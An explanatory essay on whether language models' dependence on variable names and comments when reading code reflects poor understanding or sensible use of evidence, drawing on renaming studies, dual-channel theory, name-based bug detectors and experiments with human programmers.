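# Whether reliance on names and comments in code is a flaw or a rational use of evidence

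## What is the disagreement about?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can also read code, and programmers ask them to explain functions, find errors and predict what a program will return. Besides instructions for the computer, code contains variable names, function names and comments that programmers write for other people. A computer would run a program the same way if its names were gibberish. But language models' scores tend to fall when researchers remove the names and comments or make them false, even on questions whose answers depend only on what the program does when it runs.

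Some researchers conclude from models' reliance on names and comments that the models do not understand programs. Others reply that names and comments carry real information, which human programmers also use, and that a reader who ignored it would understand code less well.

### One function under three names

A short Python function illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. It goes through a list and keeps the largest element found so far.

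```python
def largest(numbers):
    # Return the largest element of the list.
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list `[4, 9, 2]`, the function sets `best` to 4, replaces it with 9 when the loop reaches the second element, keeps 9 at the third, and returns 9. The next version has no comment and uses anonymous names, which are placeholders that give no hint of purpose.

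```python
def f0(v0):
    v1 = v0[0]
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 > v1:
            v1 = v2
    return v1
```

A further version has misleading names, meaningful ones that suggest something other than what the code does, and a false comment to match.

```python
def smallest(numbers):
    # Return the smallest element of the list.
    least = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > least:
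            least = n
    return least
```

All three return 9 for `[4, 9, 2]` and agree on every other list of numbers. The comparison sign in `smallest` is unchanged, so `least` goes from 4 to 9 just as `best` did. Researchers build such versions on purpose. In *When Names Disappear*, for example, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) use the name `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

An *identifier* is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, parameter or class, such as `largest`, `numbers` or `best`. A *comment* is a note in the code that the computer skips. In Python, it runs from a hash sign to the end of the line. The one exception is that a comment on the first or second line can set the file's character encoding, according to *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual. A program's *behaviour* is the outputs and effects it produces when run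 on given inputs.

*Intent* is what the program's author meant it to do, which can differ from its behaviour. Suppose a programmer set out to write a minimum function, called it `smallest`, and typed `>` instead of `<`. A researcher could produce identical code by renaming a correct `largest` function `smallest`. Both versions return 9 for `[4, 9, 2]`, but the function's purpose and whether it contains a bug depend on which of these happened. A reader who has only the code cannot tell, though the name is some of the best evidence.

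### Renaming, and when it changes the program

*Alpha-renaming* means replacing an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing, without changing behaviour. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, state the idea formally. Let *x* be a program and *f*(*x*) its meaning, that is, the results it produces for each input and environment. Let *g* be a permutation of all the valid identifiers, and let *T*(*g*, *x*) be the program after every name in it has changed according to *g*. Names make no difference to behaviour if, for every *g* and *x*,

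*f*(*T*(*g*, *x*)) = *f*(*x*).

The word "permutation" matters because a permutation never gives two variables the same name. A tool that renamed `n` to `best` in the function above, without also renaming `best`, would merge two variables. The loop would then compare `best` with itself, and the function would return the last element of the list, 2, instead of 9.

Alpha-renaming is one kind of *semantics-preserving transformation*, a change to a program's text that leaves its behaviour the same. Deleting the comment in `largest` is another. Such changes are common outside research, where companies obfuscate software to protect it from copying and tampering. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) lists identifier renaming among the standard obfuscation techniques, and *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) cites large-scale studies that found it popular in Android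 apps. Anyone who analyses an app with renamed identifiers has to read code much like `f0`.

The equation can fail for real programs in several ways, and in each of them the name is part of how the program works. Python lets a caller pass an argument by the parameter's name, as in `largest(numbers=[4, 9, 2])`. If `numbers` is renamed to `v0` in the function, that call stops with an error. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018), in *PEP 570*, a proposal for changing the language, point out that once callers do this, a library's author cannot rename the parameter without breaking the callers' programs. They also describe a subtler case, in which a class has a method with a parameter `arg` and a subclass redefines the method with the parameter `other_arg`. Code that passes `arg=12` then works on objects of the parent class and fails on objects of the subclass. Their remedy, intended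 for Python 3.8, is a slash in the parameter list. Callers can pass the parameters to its left only by position, so `def largest(numbers, /)` leaves the author free to rename `numbers`.

A program can also look up its own parts by name while it runs, which programmers call reflection. For example, `eval("largest([4, 9, 2])")` tells Python to execute the quoted text. A tool that renames identifiers but leaves quoted text alone will break this instruction, because the text still uses the function's old name. A program can build such text through any computation, so no tool can detect every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge this but set the problem aside because, they say, the practice is uncommon.

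Stored data raises a similar difficulty. Serialising an object means writing it out in a form that a program can load later, and the file often includes the names of the object's fields. If a programmer renames the field `price` to `v7` in the program that writes the file, a program that still looks for `price` won't find it. Python's *What can be pickled and unpickled?* explains that Python's own storage format saves a function as its name and its module's name, without any of its code, so loading fails if the module no longer contains that name.

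Tests of language models often use program fragments, which may call functions defined elsewhere. If `largest` ended with `return to_cents(best)`, a reader of the fragment would have little besides the name `to_cents` to show what that step does. Changing the name only in the fragment would break the program, while changing it throughout the program would preserve behaviour but remove most of what the reader knew about the step. For this reason, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose Face/Off study renames identifiers to test models, limit their standard renaming to names defined in the fragment and exclude cases where a name can affect run-time lookup or outside interaction.

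### Two channels

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, by Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), is a theoretical paper about why programs contain material that the computer does not need. In their account, code combines an algorithmic channel, which specifies what the machine executes, with a natural-language channel of identifiers and comments, which explains purpose and context to people. The machine uses only the algorithmic channel, while people read both and rely on the natural-language one to save effort. For example, a programmer who sees a function correctly named `quicksort`, after a standard sorting method, does not need to step through the algorithm. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), called software "bimodal", but Casalnuovo and colleagues dropped the word because the two channels operate at the same time rather than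 as alternative states.

They describe the difference between the audiences in terms of probability. Given a compiler and a platform, a correct program text has one interpretation for the machine, with probability 1. A human reader usually does not compute the full meaning, but uses cues in the text *l* to guess what the writer meant, which gives a distribution *p*(*m′* | *l*) over possible meanings *m′*. Both channels supply cues, since a familiar loop is a cue as well as a familiar name. A reader who glances at `largest` assigns nearly all the probability to "returns the maximum". With `f0`, the reader has to work this out from the loop. With `smallest`, the two channels suggest opposite meanings, and the probabilities depend on how closely the reader looks at the comparison sign.

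The "constraints" in the title arise because a programmer writes for both audiences at once. Someone who codes a running maximum does not pick a variable name at random. Programmers use a small, conventional selection of the many texts that would have the same effect, so certain names regularly occur with certain shapes of code. A statistical model can learn that pairing. The pairing also makes a mismatch informative. Casalnuovo and colleagues expect that where the channels disagree, the code is probably confusing or defective. *Dual Channel Software Engineering*, the abstract of a talk by Barr, gives the example of an identifier called "secret" whose value the program prints to the screen. A reviewer should look into this even though nothing is wrong in the algorithmic channel.

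The evidence for the theory is indirect. Code is more repetitive than ordinary language, and its grammar does not fully account for the difference, but Casalnuovo and colleagues concede that the mechanisms behind programmers' choices are not yet well understood. The basic division between the channels is better supported. *NatGen* (2022) bases a training method on it and explains that a tool can rewrite a program heavily without changing what it does because the algorithmic channel has an exact meaning. Both sides of the dispute about language models can accept this division, but they disagree about how a reader should treat each channel.

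### The two positions

Those who see a flaw argue from invariance. What `largest` returns for `[4, 9, 2]` depends only on the algorithmic channel, and alpha-renaming does not change that channel's meaning. A reader who worked out the answer from the program would therefore give 9 under all three names. If a model predicts 9 for `largest` and 2 for `smallest`, it was relying on the name. Its correct answer for `largest` then loses most of its value as evidence, because the name would have produced that answer whatever the loop did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues hold a strong form of this view. They write that proper understanding of a programming language requires identifying its invariances, and they contrast it with "shortcut learning", the use of weak correlations that fail outside the training data. Their experiments used models that are now old, but the argument does not depend on which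 model one tests. Le and colleagues predict that if a model fully comprehends code, removing the names should mainly hurt its summaries of a program's purpose and leave its predictions of the program's output largely intact. On this view, high scores on ordinary, well-named code show little until someone has retested the model with the names changed.

Those who defend the reliance point out that programmers choose names to inform readers, as when a function is called `largest` to show what it returns. The name is therefore a cue, a feature that helps predict the answer without guaranteeing it. Over the programs that people actually write, a reader who combines the name sensibly with the loop should be right at least as often as one who ignores it. When the question is about intent, or about a function whose body the reader cannot see, there may be little other evidence. *A Survey of Machine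 Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, published in 2017, states the general principle, which it calls the "naturalness hypothesis", that software is a form of human communication with statistical regularities that tools can exploit. On this view, a lower score without names is expected, because the test removed information that a good reader would have used. The failure on `smallest` is also understandable, because somebody planted a false name and a reader who normally deals with honest programmers had good reason to believe it.

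### Three questions in one

The two arguments answer different questions, so neither refutes the other. One question is whether names are informative, which concerns programmers and the code they write and can be answered without testing a language model. Surveys of real code can show how often a function called `smallest` returns the smallest element, and experiments on people can show how much sooner readers understand the function when they see its name.

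Whether models weigh names well is a separate question, judged here by *calibrated reliance*, which means giving a cue as much weight as its reliability in the setting warrants. Even if names were accurate 99 times in 100, a model would be wrong to trust the name `smallest` over a short, visible loop that contradicts it. A lower score when names are removed does not by itself show poor calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated reader can do worse without a useful cue. Shen and colleagues also accept that exploiting the correlation between names and behaviour is often beneficial, and ask whether the dependence stays calibrated when names are missing or conflict with the code.

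What a test should require depends on how people want to use the model. Casalnuovo and colleagues recommend using names and comments to guide where analysis effort should go, but only "in a non-adversarial setting". An analyst taking apart a hostile program works in an adversarial setting and needs the answer 9 whatever the function is called. A team that wants summaries of its own carefully named code may gain nothing from a model that gives up accuracy on that code to do better on `f0`. In code review, the most useful response to `smallest` is a warning that the name doesn't match what the loop does, rather than 9 or 2, but a test that scores only the returned value gives no credit for that warning.

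## What do names and comments tell a reader that the code does not?

Names make up much of a program's text. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that variable and function names account for about a third of the words and symbols in large open-source projects, and two thirds of the characters. Whether names add anything to the rest of the program depends on what the reader wants to find out.

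### Behaviour and intent

Information theory makes the difference between behaviour and intent exact. Let *C* be a program with anonymous names and no comments, *N* the original names and comments, and *Y* the value the program returns for some given input. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures uncertainty about *Y* in bits. It is zero when only one value is possible and one bit when two values are equally likely. *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows *C*. A complete program with no random steps returns a single value for each input, so

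*H*(*Y* | *C*) = 0.

The information that the names add is the further drop in uncertainty when the reader learns *N* as well:

*I*(*Y*; *N* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *N*, *C*).

A reader of unlimited ability can work out everything that follows from the code *C*, including what the function returns for `[4, 9, 2]`. The entropy of that output, given *C*, is therefore already zero for this reader. Entropy is never negative, so the name `largest` cannot reduce it further.

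This holds only if the reader has the whole program. If a fragment ends with a call to `to_cents`, which is defined elsewhere, *C* does not determine *Y*, and the name gives the reader information about behaviour too.

Even when the program is complete, *C* does not determine what the author meant the function to do (*G*), because programmers make mistakes. In an invented example, 100 functions contain exactly the loop from `largest`. In 97 of them, the author wanted the maximum and chose the name `largest`. In two, the author wanted the minimum, chose `smallest` and typed the wrong comparison sign. In the last, the author wanted the maximum but accidentally left the name `smallest` on the function, perhaps after copying it from another file.

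A reader who sees only the loop should give a probability of 2% to "the author wanted the minimum", which corresponds to an uncertainty *H*(*G* | *C*) of about 0.14 bits. Seeing the names too lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.03 bits, so *I*(*G*; *N* | *C*) is about 0.11 bits. The gain is small because 97 of the names only confirm what the loop already suggested. But for the three functions called `smallest`, the probability that the author wanted the minimum rises from 2% to 67%, so a name can matter much more than the average suggests in the few cases where something has gone wrong.

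### Readers with limited time

The equation *H*(*Y* | *C*) = 0 means that the code *C* fully determines *Y*, but it doesn't account for the work of deriving *Y* from the code. Two seven-digit numbers also determine their product, but most people would still find it helpful to have the answer written down.

A simple sorting routine that compares every pair of elements makes 66 comparisons on a list of 12 numbers. A reader who traces them by hand will probably make a mistake, and one who gives up halfway is left with several possible answers. If the function is named `sort_ascending`, either reader can just write the numbers in order. The name therefore reduces these readers' uncertainty about *Y*, even though the formula puts the reduction at zero because it assumes a reader who never tires or errs.

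Names can also let a reader check what code does instead of working it out. A reader who expects a sort from the name needs to check whether the loops cover the whole list and which way the comparison sign points. This is easier than working out what two nested loops do, but it is safe only if the reader actually checks the comparison sign.

### The concept assignment problem

Software engineers were discussing the gap between code and purpose long before language models. In 1993, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, described the task of discovering human concepts in a program and matching them to the parts of the code that carry them out. They called it the concept assignment problem. Their opening example is a line of pseudocode that reserves a seat on a flight. Here it is with its own names, and then with anonymous ones:

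```
if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat, customer)
if (v0 = f0(v1)) && f1(v0) then f2(v0, v2)
```

The anonymous line still shows that the program obtains something, tests it and, if the test succeeds, passes it on together with something else. The same line could just as well assign a hospital bed to a patient or lend a library book. Reading the bodies of `f0`, `f1` and `f2` would not help much, because they would consist of operations on numbers and tables.

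Biggerstaff and colleagues explain this by dividing concepts into two classes. Programming-oriented concepts, such as searching, sorting or numerical integration, are patterns of computation that a tool can recognise by analysing the structure of the code. Human-oriented concepts, such as reserving a seat or acquiring a target, belong to the world outside the program. The researchers argue that, beyond a small area of general-purpose computation, no algorithm can infer such concepts from operations on data with complete confidence. A reader has to weigh clues from the words in names and comments, the statements that appear next to each other, and the conventions of the field. In the terms used above, `largest` is close to a programming-oriented concept, so a reader can learn nearly everything from its loop, whereas *H*(*G* | *C*) is much larger for the seat reservation.

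In *The use of domain knowledge in program understanding*, Rugaber asks readers to imagine a program with no comments or indentation and with all its identifiers replaced by random names. He judges that understanding it would be "difficult if not impossible". He credits the idea to a 1989 work by Biggerstaff. This is a thought experiment, so the judgment doesn't rest on any measurements. It is clearly too strong for a function as short as `f0`. It is more plausible for Rugaber's own example, a program that computes income tax, where the arithmetic is simple but changing it to fit a new law takes legal and financial knowledge.

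Biggerstaff and colleagues also follow a reader through real code from the debugger of a window system written in C. The reader finds a block of declarations with names such as `brkpts`, `brkat` and `nbrkpts`, and a comment describing `brkpts` as "Bytes to be restored at bkpts". Someone who knows nothing about debuggers can tell that these variables belong together, because they stand between blank lines and share parts of their names. But the reader needs outside knowledge to say what the variables are for. A debugger sets a breakpoint, a place where the program should halt, by saving the original instruction and putting an interrupt in its place. It restores the original afterwards. A reader who knows this can guess that `brkpts` holds the saved bytes and `brkat` their locations. To confirm the guess, the reader searches for functions that use these variables, finds `set_brkpt` and `restore_brkpt`,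 and reads their source.

The reader finds one piece of the mechanism, the interrupt routine, in a different way. The hardware starts this routine, so no other function calls it, and the reader finds it by looking for other functions that use the same variables. In this account, most of the early guesses come from names, and the reader uses the program's structure to check them and to find the interrupt routine.

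The same researchers built an experimental tool that combined such clues using a network of concepts with weighted links. In one trial, they picked out by hand the 27 most important human-oriented concepts in three files of about 600 lines. The tool recognised 20 of them, all those in its stored knowledge of the field, and raised three false alarms. The researchers called their small experiments promising but not definitive, and this one came from the field for which they had the most training data. The tool also used clues other than names, so the trial does not show how much the names contributed.

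The central hypothesis of *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem* (1994) is that recognising structural patterns is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a program. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues name identifiers and comments as the two main sources of information about a program's field. They add that many functions have no comments, so understanding those functions depends almost entirely on the identifiers.

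### One text with two histories

If names are evidence of intent, a name that contradicts the code should make a reader suspicious, but the reader can't tell from the function's text alone whether the name or the code is wrong. A function called `smallest` that returns the largest value could be a minimum function with a mistyped comparison sign or a correct `largest` that somebody renamed.

No reader, however skilled, can tell the two cases apart from that text alone. Any procedure for judging the text, whether a person, a program or a language model carries it out, receives the same input in both cases. It therefore gives the same answer in both or, if it involves chance, gives each answer with the same probability. Evidence from outside the function would help, such as a test, the history of edits or a caller. If another part of the program passes `smallest` a list of prices and displays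 the result as the cheapest offer, the loop is wrong. If it instead passes a list of bids and declares the result the winner, the name is wrong.

A reader who ignores names is worse off. If *r* decides whether a function contains a bug, and its verdict never changes under alpha-renaming, it must give `largest` and `smallest` the same verdict. It can flag every function with this loop and be wrong about nearly all of them, or flag none and miss the two faulty ones. Some bugs are visible without names. For instance, every version of the function stops with an error on an empty list because it tries to read a first element that does not exist. But when code runs without error and computes the wrong thing, it is wrong because it doesn't do what the programmer intended, and a single function with anonymous names may give no evidence of that intention.

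This limits what an experimenter can fairly conclude from planted names. The person who renamed `largest` knows that the loop is correct, but the model under test receives only the text. If the model answers that the comparison sign looks reversed, that is a reasonable guess about intent, and it would be right if a programmer had mistyped the sign. The same reasoning does not excuse a wrong prediction of output. The function returns 9 for `[4, 9, 2]` whether someone changed the name or mistyped the sign, so a prediction of 2 is wrong in both cases.

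### Finding bugs by name

Several groups have built tools that search for this kind of conflict, often in calls that pass arguments in the wrong order. *Argument selection defect*, a page in the 2025.3 documentation from the toolmaker JetBrains, gives an example in C++. A function `get_User` takes a `company_id` and then a `user_id`, but a programmer calls it as `get_User(user_id, company_id)`. Both values are 64-bit integers, so the compiler accepts the call. With anonymous names, the call would read something like `f0(v3, v2)`, and nothing about it would look wrong.

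*Detecting argument selection defects* (Rice, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for catching such mistakes in Java programs. A later implementation for the Java checker Error Prone, documented in Rice's *Class ArgumentSelectionDefectChecker*, measures how much each argument's name differs from the name of the parameter that receives it, then tries the arguments in other orders. If another order brings the names closer together, the programmer may have swapped the arguments by accident. One way to measure the difference is to count the single-letter edits needed to turn one name into the other. Turning `user_id` into `company_id` takes seven edits, as does the reverse, so the call in the JetBrains example has a total distance of 14. Swapping the arguments reduces it to zero.

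Rice and colleagues ran their algorithm on 200 million lines of Google's internal code and 10 million lines of mostly open-source code from outside the company. They found defects even in large, mature projects, including OpenJDK, a widely used implementation of Java. Users can adjust the algorithm's sensitivity, which affects how many of its warnings are correct and how many defects it catches. Rice and colleagues also drew design advice from the defects, since the probability of a wrong argument rises markedly once a method takes more than five arguments.

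Comparing spellings can miss that two names are close in meaning, because such names may share hardly a letter. Pradel and Sen's *DeepBugs* (2018) replaces hand-written rules with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into classes, and represents names by their meaning instead of their spelling. Training the classifier requires both correct and incorrect code. Correct code is plentiful, so the researchers took existing programs, assumed that they were mostly right, and produced likely bugs by making simple changes to the text, such as swapping two arguments.

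The resulting detectors distinguished correct from incorrect code with 89% to 95% accuracy on a corpus of 150,000 JavaScript files, taking less than 20 milliseconds per file. This accuracy was measured on artificial bugs, which are far more common in the training examples than real bugs are in working programs. More tellingly, the detectors found 102 real programming mistakes, and 68% of their warnings were correct, which implies about 150 warnings and 48 false alarms. Warnings this accurate are useful to a reviewer who can dismiss a bad one in a minute, but they would be a poor basis for changing code automatically.

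*Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) presents SwapD, a detector for swapped arguments. It splits names into smaller units of meaning and combines name comparison with statistics about how programmers usually call a function. The statistics reduce false alarms and also uncover bugs that comparing names would miss. In the program GPaste, SwapD found a faulty call that passed `xinput_error_base` before `xinput_event_base`. The function's declaration listed no parameter names to compare the arguments with, so SwapD could detect the unusual order only from how other programmers called the function.

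Every real mistake that these tools find is a case in which *I*(*G*; *N* | *C*) is positive in practice. The program compiled and had a definite behavior, and the names revealed that this behavior was not what the programmer wanted. The tools cannot show how often names reveal mistakes overall, because they look for only a few kinds of error that are easy to define.

### Should analysis tools read names?

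In *Natural language is a programming language*, Ernst (2017) argues from results of this kind that tools for analysing software should use tests, documentation, variable names and the history of a project as well as the program's instructions. Researchers who analyse software usually treat a program as only a sequence of instructions, so that they can apply mathematical methods to it. Ernst grants that this has worked well but calls the view limited and foreign to working programmers, who use the other sources too. He describes four techniques that find bugs or generate code, each using a different source of language: error messages, variable names, the documentation of procedures, and questions from users.

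*Program Comprehension* (1995) argues that names and comments are informal hints that tend to be out of date, so a fully automatic tool has to ignore them and use only the formal text of the program. The objection is fair, and how often names are wrong matters a great deal, but the strength of the objection depends on what the tool does with a hint. A compiler that sped up a program by assuming that `smallest` returns the smallest element would break every program in which the assumption failed. A tool that prints a warning for a person to consider can still be useful if it is wrong about a third of the time, as *DeepBugs* was. An outdated name can even be worth a warning, since somebody ought to correct it.

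### How much of a name the code already contains

The case for names has a limit, because part of what a name conveys is already in the code. A programmer who sees `f0` and works out its loop could suggest the name `largest` without ever having seen the original. The uncertainty that remains about the names once the code is known, *H*(*N* | *C*), sets a ceiling on what they can add about intent:

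*I*(*G*; *N* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*N* | *C*).

If names were perfectly predictable from code, they would add no information. In the example of the 100 functions, where 97 are named `largest` and three are named `smallest`, a name can provide at most about 0.19 bits of information on average, and these names provide 0.11 bits.

Names in real code are partly predictable. Alpern and colleagues cite a system that Raychev trained on large amounts of code, which predicted variable names with 62% accuracy. They also cite a study by Liu and others in which a function's body was in many cases enough to construct a good name for it. Some predictions are easy because real code contains many conventional single-letter names, such as `i` for a loop counter. Predicting those correctly is little evidence that a system can recover a name like `seat`.

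Alpern and colleagues had programmers attempt the same task. In one experiment, 71 people read a Python program, written for the study, that scored a dairy company's quiz and picked the winners. Its variables had single letters or labels such as `GLOBAL_C` for names, and the participants had to supply better ones. In another, 45 people did this for three short functions from public code libraries, all named `foo`. One filtered a list, another produced a random string, and the third converted text from one naming style to another.

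Two participants rarely chose the same name for a variable. For the median variable, the chance was 6.0%. Yet many of the names expressed the same idea in different words. For the number of points that a correct answer earns, the 70 responses included 38 different names, none used more than eight times, but 95% of the responses contained "score", "points" or something equivalent. The names differed more in their details. For a variable that held one person's quiz entry, 92% mentioned answers, but only 37% indicated that the answers belonged to a participant. A test that accepts only the exact original name will therefore underestimate how much of its meaning a reader can recover.

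These experiments do not show that readers can always recover the core of a name from structure. In the quiz experiment, participants had a description of the program in Hebrew and the functions kept long, descriptive names, so they knew the program was a quiz before they named anything. Participants in the experiment with library functions had much less help, but the researchers had deliberately chosen simple code that required no knowledge of any particular field. Filtering a list is what Biggerstaff and colleagues call a programming-oriented concept, the kind that structure reveals best. Neither experiment tested whether readers could recognize a concept from outside programming, such as an airline, in table operations without meaningful names.

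Name-based bug detection relies on this partial predictability, since `smallest` stands out only to a reader who expected a name like `largest`.

A name reconstructed from the code, unlike the original, adds no information about *G* beyond what *C* already held, because it depends only on *C*. It may still save a hurried reader a good deal of tracing. But if the names were removed from the two faulty functions in the example, a tool that restored names from the loop would call both `largest`. The code would then look correct, and the only sign of the bug would be gone.

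## How much do human programmers depend on names, and are they misled by bad ones?

Human programmers have limited time, so names should help them even when the code alone contains enough information to work out the answer. Experiments on programmers mostly support this, although the size of the benefit depends on the task and on how good the original names were.

### Beacons and two ways of reading

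Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, describe a *beacon* as an element of code that gives the reader a clue to the code's function beyond the element's own immediate use. The name `largest` is a beacon. So is a familiar structure, such as three lines that swap two elements of a list, which suggest that the function sorts or reverses something.

Beacons make *top-down comprehension* possible. The reader guesses the code's purpose from a few clues, then looks for details that confirm or contradict the guess. Without beacons, the reader has to work *bottom-up*, reading the statements one at a time and grouping them into larger steps until the purpose is clear.

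Bottom-up reading is hard partly because people can hold only a few items in mind at once. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, cite research that puts the limit at three to five. In their example, the call `drawCell(a, b, c, d, e, f)` gives the reader six unrelated values to remember. If the call is `drawCell(x, y, size, r, g, b)`, the reader can combine `x` and `y` into a position and `r`, `g` and `b` into a colour, which leaves only three items to remember.

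Siegmund and other colleagues looked for traces of these processes in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Programmers in the scanner either did *output prediction* (stating what a program returns for a given input without running it) or looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. Feitelson (2021) reports in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that working out what code does engaged areas that handle working memory, attention and language, and that these differed from the areas engaged by looking for syntax errors.

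A follow-up compared output prediction with and without meaningful cues in the code. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the relevant brain areas were significantly less active when the cues were present. This suggests that the cues save effort, but Feitelson points out that some of this brain-imaging work scrambled names with a letter-exchange cipher, which turned `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into `ecoamKayiEoaikAmKayiEckqmqca`. He considers such strings distracting in themselves, so some of the extra activity may have come from the distraction rather than the loss of meaning.

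### Finding defects

In 2017, Hofmeister and colleagues measured how names affect the speed at which programmers find defects. In their online experiment, 72 professional C# developers each searched six 15-line functions containing one defect apiece. Three functions had a semantic defect, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing, and three had a syntax error. Every developer saw some functions with full words as names, some with abbreviations such as `rqs` for `request`, and some with single letters. Short names could plausibly have helped, because people remember lists of short strings more easily than lists of long ones.

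One of the functions was supposed to join two lists of the same length. These are the two lines that copy the elements, first with words and then with letters:

```csharp
result[index] = first;
result[index + 1] = second;

e[f] = g;
e[f + 1] = h;
```

The bug is in the second line of each pair, which should put elements of the second list at position `index + length`, after the whole first list. Currently, joining `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]` gives `[1, 2, 4, 0]`, because the 2 overwrites the 3 and nothing fills the last position.

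Developers took a median of 84 seconds to find a semantic defect when names were words, 99 when they were abbreviations and 100 when they were letters. Hofmeister and colleagues converted the times into speeds, so that a few very slow answers would not dominate, and found that developers located 19% more defects per minute with words than with the other two styles. If names made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in 200. Letters and abbreviations did not differ significantly. Names had no significant effect on the search for syntax errors, which makes sense because a reader can spot a missing semicolon without knowing what any variable is for.

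The 19% figure measures only speed. The researchers excluded developers who needed more than three attempts at a defect, so the experiment cannot show whether single-letter names make people miss more defects.

The result for abbreviations may not apply to short names in general. Most of them came from a mechanical rule that kept the first three consonants, so `start` became `str`. Feitelson notes that programmers would expect `str` to be a string, when here it was a list of integers. Lawrie and colleagues earlier tested abbreviations that kept more of the original name, such as `isPriNum` for `isPrimeNumber`, and found that readers did about as well with them as with full words.

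Every function also began with a comment that stated its purpose and explained each variable, so a developer who forgot what `e` stood for could scroll up and find out. Developers did use the comments this way, since they spent significantly less time on them when the names were words. The experiment therefore measured how much having to look up a meaning hinders developers. Not having the meaning at all would probably hinder them more.

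The comments stayed the same throughout, so this experiment does not show how much they helped or what a false one would have done. None of the experiments described below compares readers who saw a helpful comment, a false one and none at all, so they don't answer these questions either. Their results for names may not carry over to comments. Feitelson gives a practical reason for experimenters to leave comments out. A comment at the top of a function is there to save people from reading the function, so leaving it in can defeat an experiment about reading, though removing it makes the situation less natural.

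### Changing a larger program

A 15-line function fits on one screen, but in a program of a thousand lines a reader first has to find the relevant part, and names can help with that too. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* because companies rename identifiers to protect software from tampering. Students played the attackers, working on a car-racing game and a chat program, each with slightly more than 1,000 lines of Java. The researchers had reconstructed the code from the compiled programs, as a real attacker would. The students could run the programs and use a debugger.

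Two of the experiments compared the original names with random ones, one with 10 master's students in Trento and the other with 22 doctoral students in Turin. Each student spent up to two hours on each of the two programs, one with its original names and the other with random names for its classes, fields and methods (functions that belong to a class). For each program, students had to answer two comprehension questions, such as which lines of the racing game count the laps, and make two changes, such as stopping the car from ever using up fuel.

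With random names, the students' accuracy on the comprehension questions hardly changed, but their correct answers took more than twice as long. Across the two experiments, 34 of 56 answers (61%) were correct with the original names and 35 of 64 (55%) with random names, and the difference was not significant in either experiment. Correct answers took an average of 7.4 minutes with the original names and 19.0 with random names in Trento, and 4.8 and 12.5 minutes in Turin.

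When students had to change the programs, however, they got 48 of 56 changes (86%) right with the original names but only 32 of 60 (53%) with random ones. The difference was significant in both experiments. One likely reason is that someone changing a program has to understand how the affected lines interact with the rest, while someone answering a question can stop once they find the right place.

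Ceccato and colleagues also tested a form of obfuscation that leaves names alone and adds fake branches, which never run but look as though they might. The fake branches roughly tripled the length of the programs but had no significant effect on how many tasks 16 master's students completed correctly. Direct comparisons between random names and fake branches were less decisive. In the clearest result, 13 bachelor's students took an average of 32.9 minutes to reach a correct comprehension answer with random names and 17.9 minutes with fake branches.

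If experienced programmers are good at using beacons, removing the beacons should hurt them more than it hurts beginners. In *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*, Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues (2018) partially repeated these experiments with 66 students and found something like this. Experienced students generally understood more, but obfuscation narrowed their lead considerably. But Ceccato and colleagues found no significant sign that obfuscation affected experienced and inexperienced students differently, and in the defect-finding experiment, short names affected the fastest developers least.

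### When the original names mislead

Comparing code that has random names with the original code shows how much names help readers, but the result depends on how good the original names are. Avidan and Feitelson discovered this by accident in 2017. They asked nine professional developers at a large technology company in Israel to explain what six functions from widely used Java libraries did. The researchers replaced each function's own name with `xxx` and removed its comments, so that only the variable names could help.

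Some developers read a function with its original variable names. Others first saw single letters in place of the names, then the real names of either the parameters or the local variables, and finally all the names. The researchers timed each developer until they explained the function correctly, even if they had seen some names by then. The second group's times are therefore probably shorter than they would have been with no names at all.

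| Function | What it does | Minutes with original names | Minutes starting from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first place where any of several strings occurs | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the pieces of text between two tags | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| `replaceChars` | Replaces individual characters with others | 4.5–10, half of the answers wrong | 8–12 |
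| `repeat` | Repeats a string a given number of times | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a string by replacing its middle | About the same as from letters, with one wrong answer and one developer who gave up | About the same as with original names |

The original names saved a significant amount of time on the first three functions. They also helped readers notice details in the code. The `reverse` function stops one place before its end index, as a `- 1` in the code shows. Every developer who started with letters in place of names missed what this meant until the name `endIndexExclusive` appeared. One of them said he had seen the `- 1` from the start but had misinterpreted it.

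For the other three functions, the original names brought no clear advantage, and in two of them the names misled people. The parameters of `replaceChars` are a text, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names concluded that the function replaces one string with another, but it replaces each character separately. Given "banana", "an" and "ox", it turns every "a" into "o" and every "n" into "x", producing "boxoxo". Replacing the whole string "an" with "ox" would produce "boxoxa". Everyone who started with letters in place of the names got this function right.

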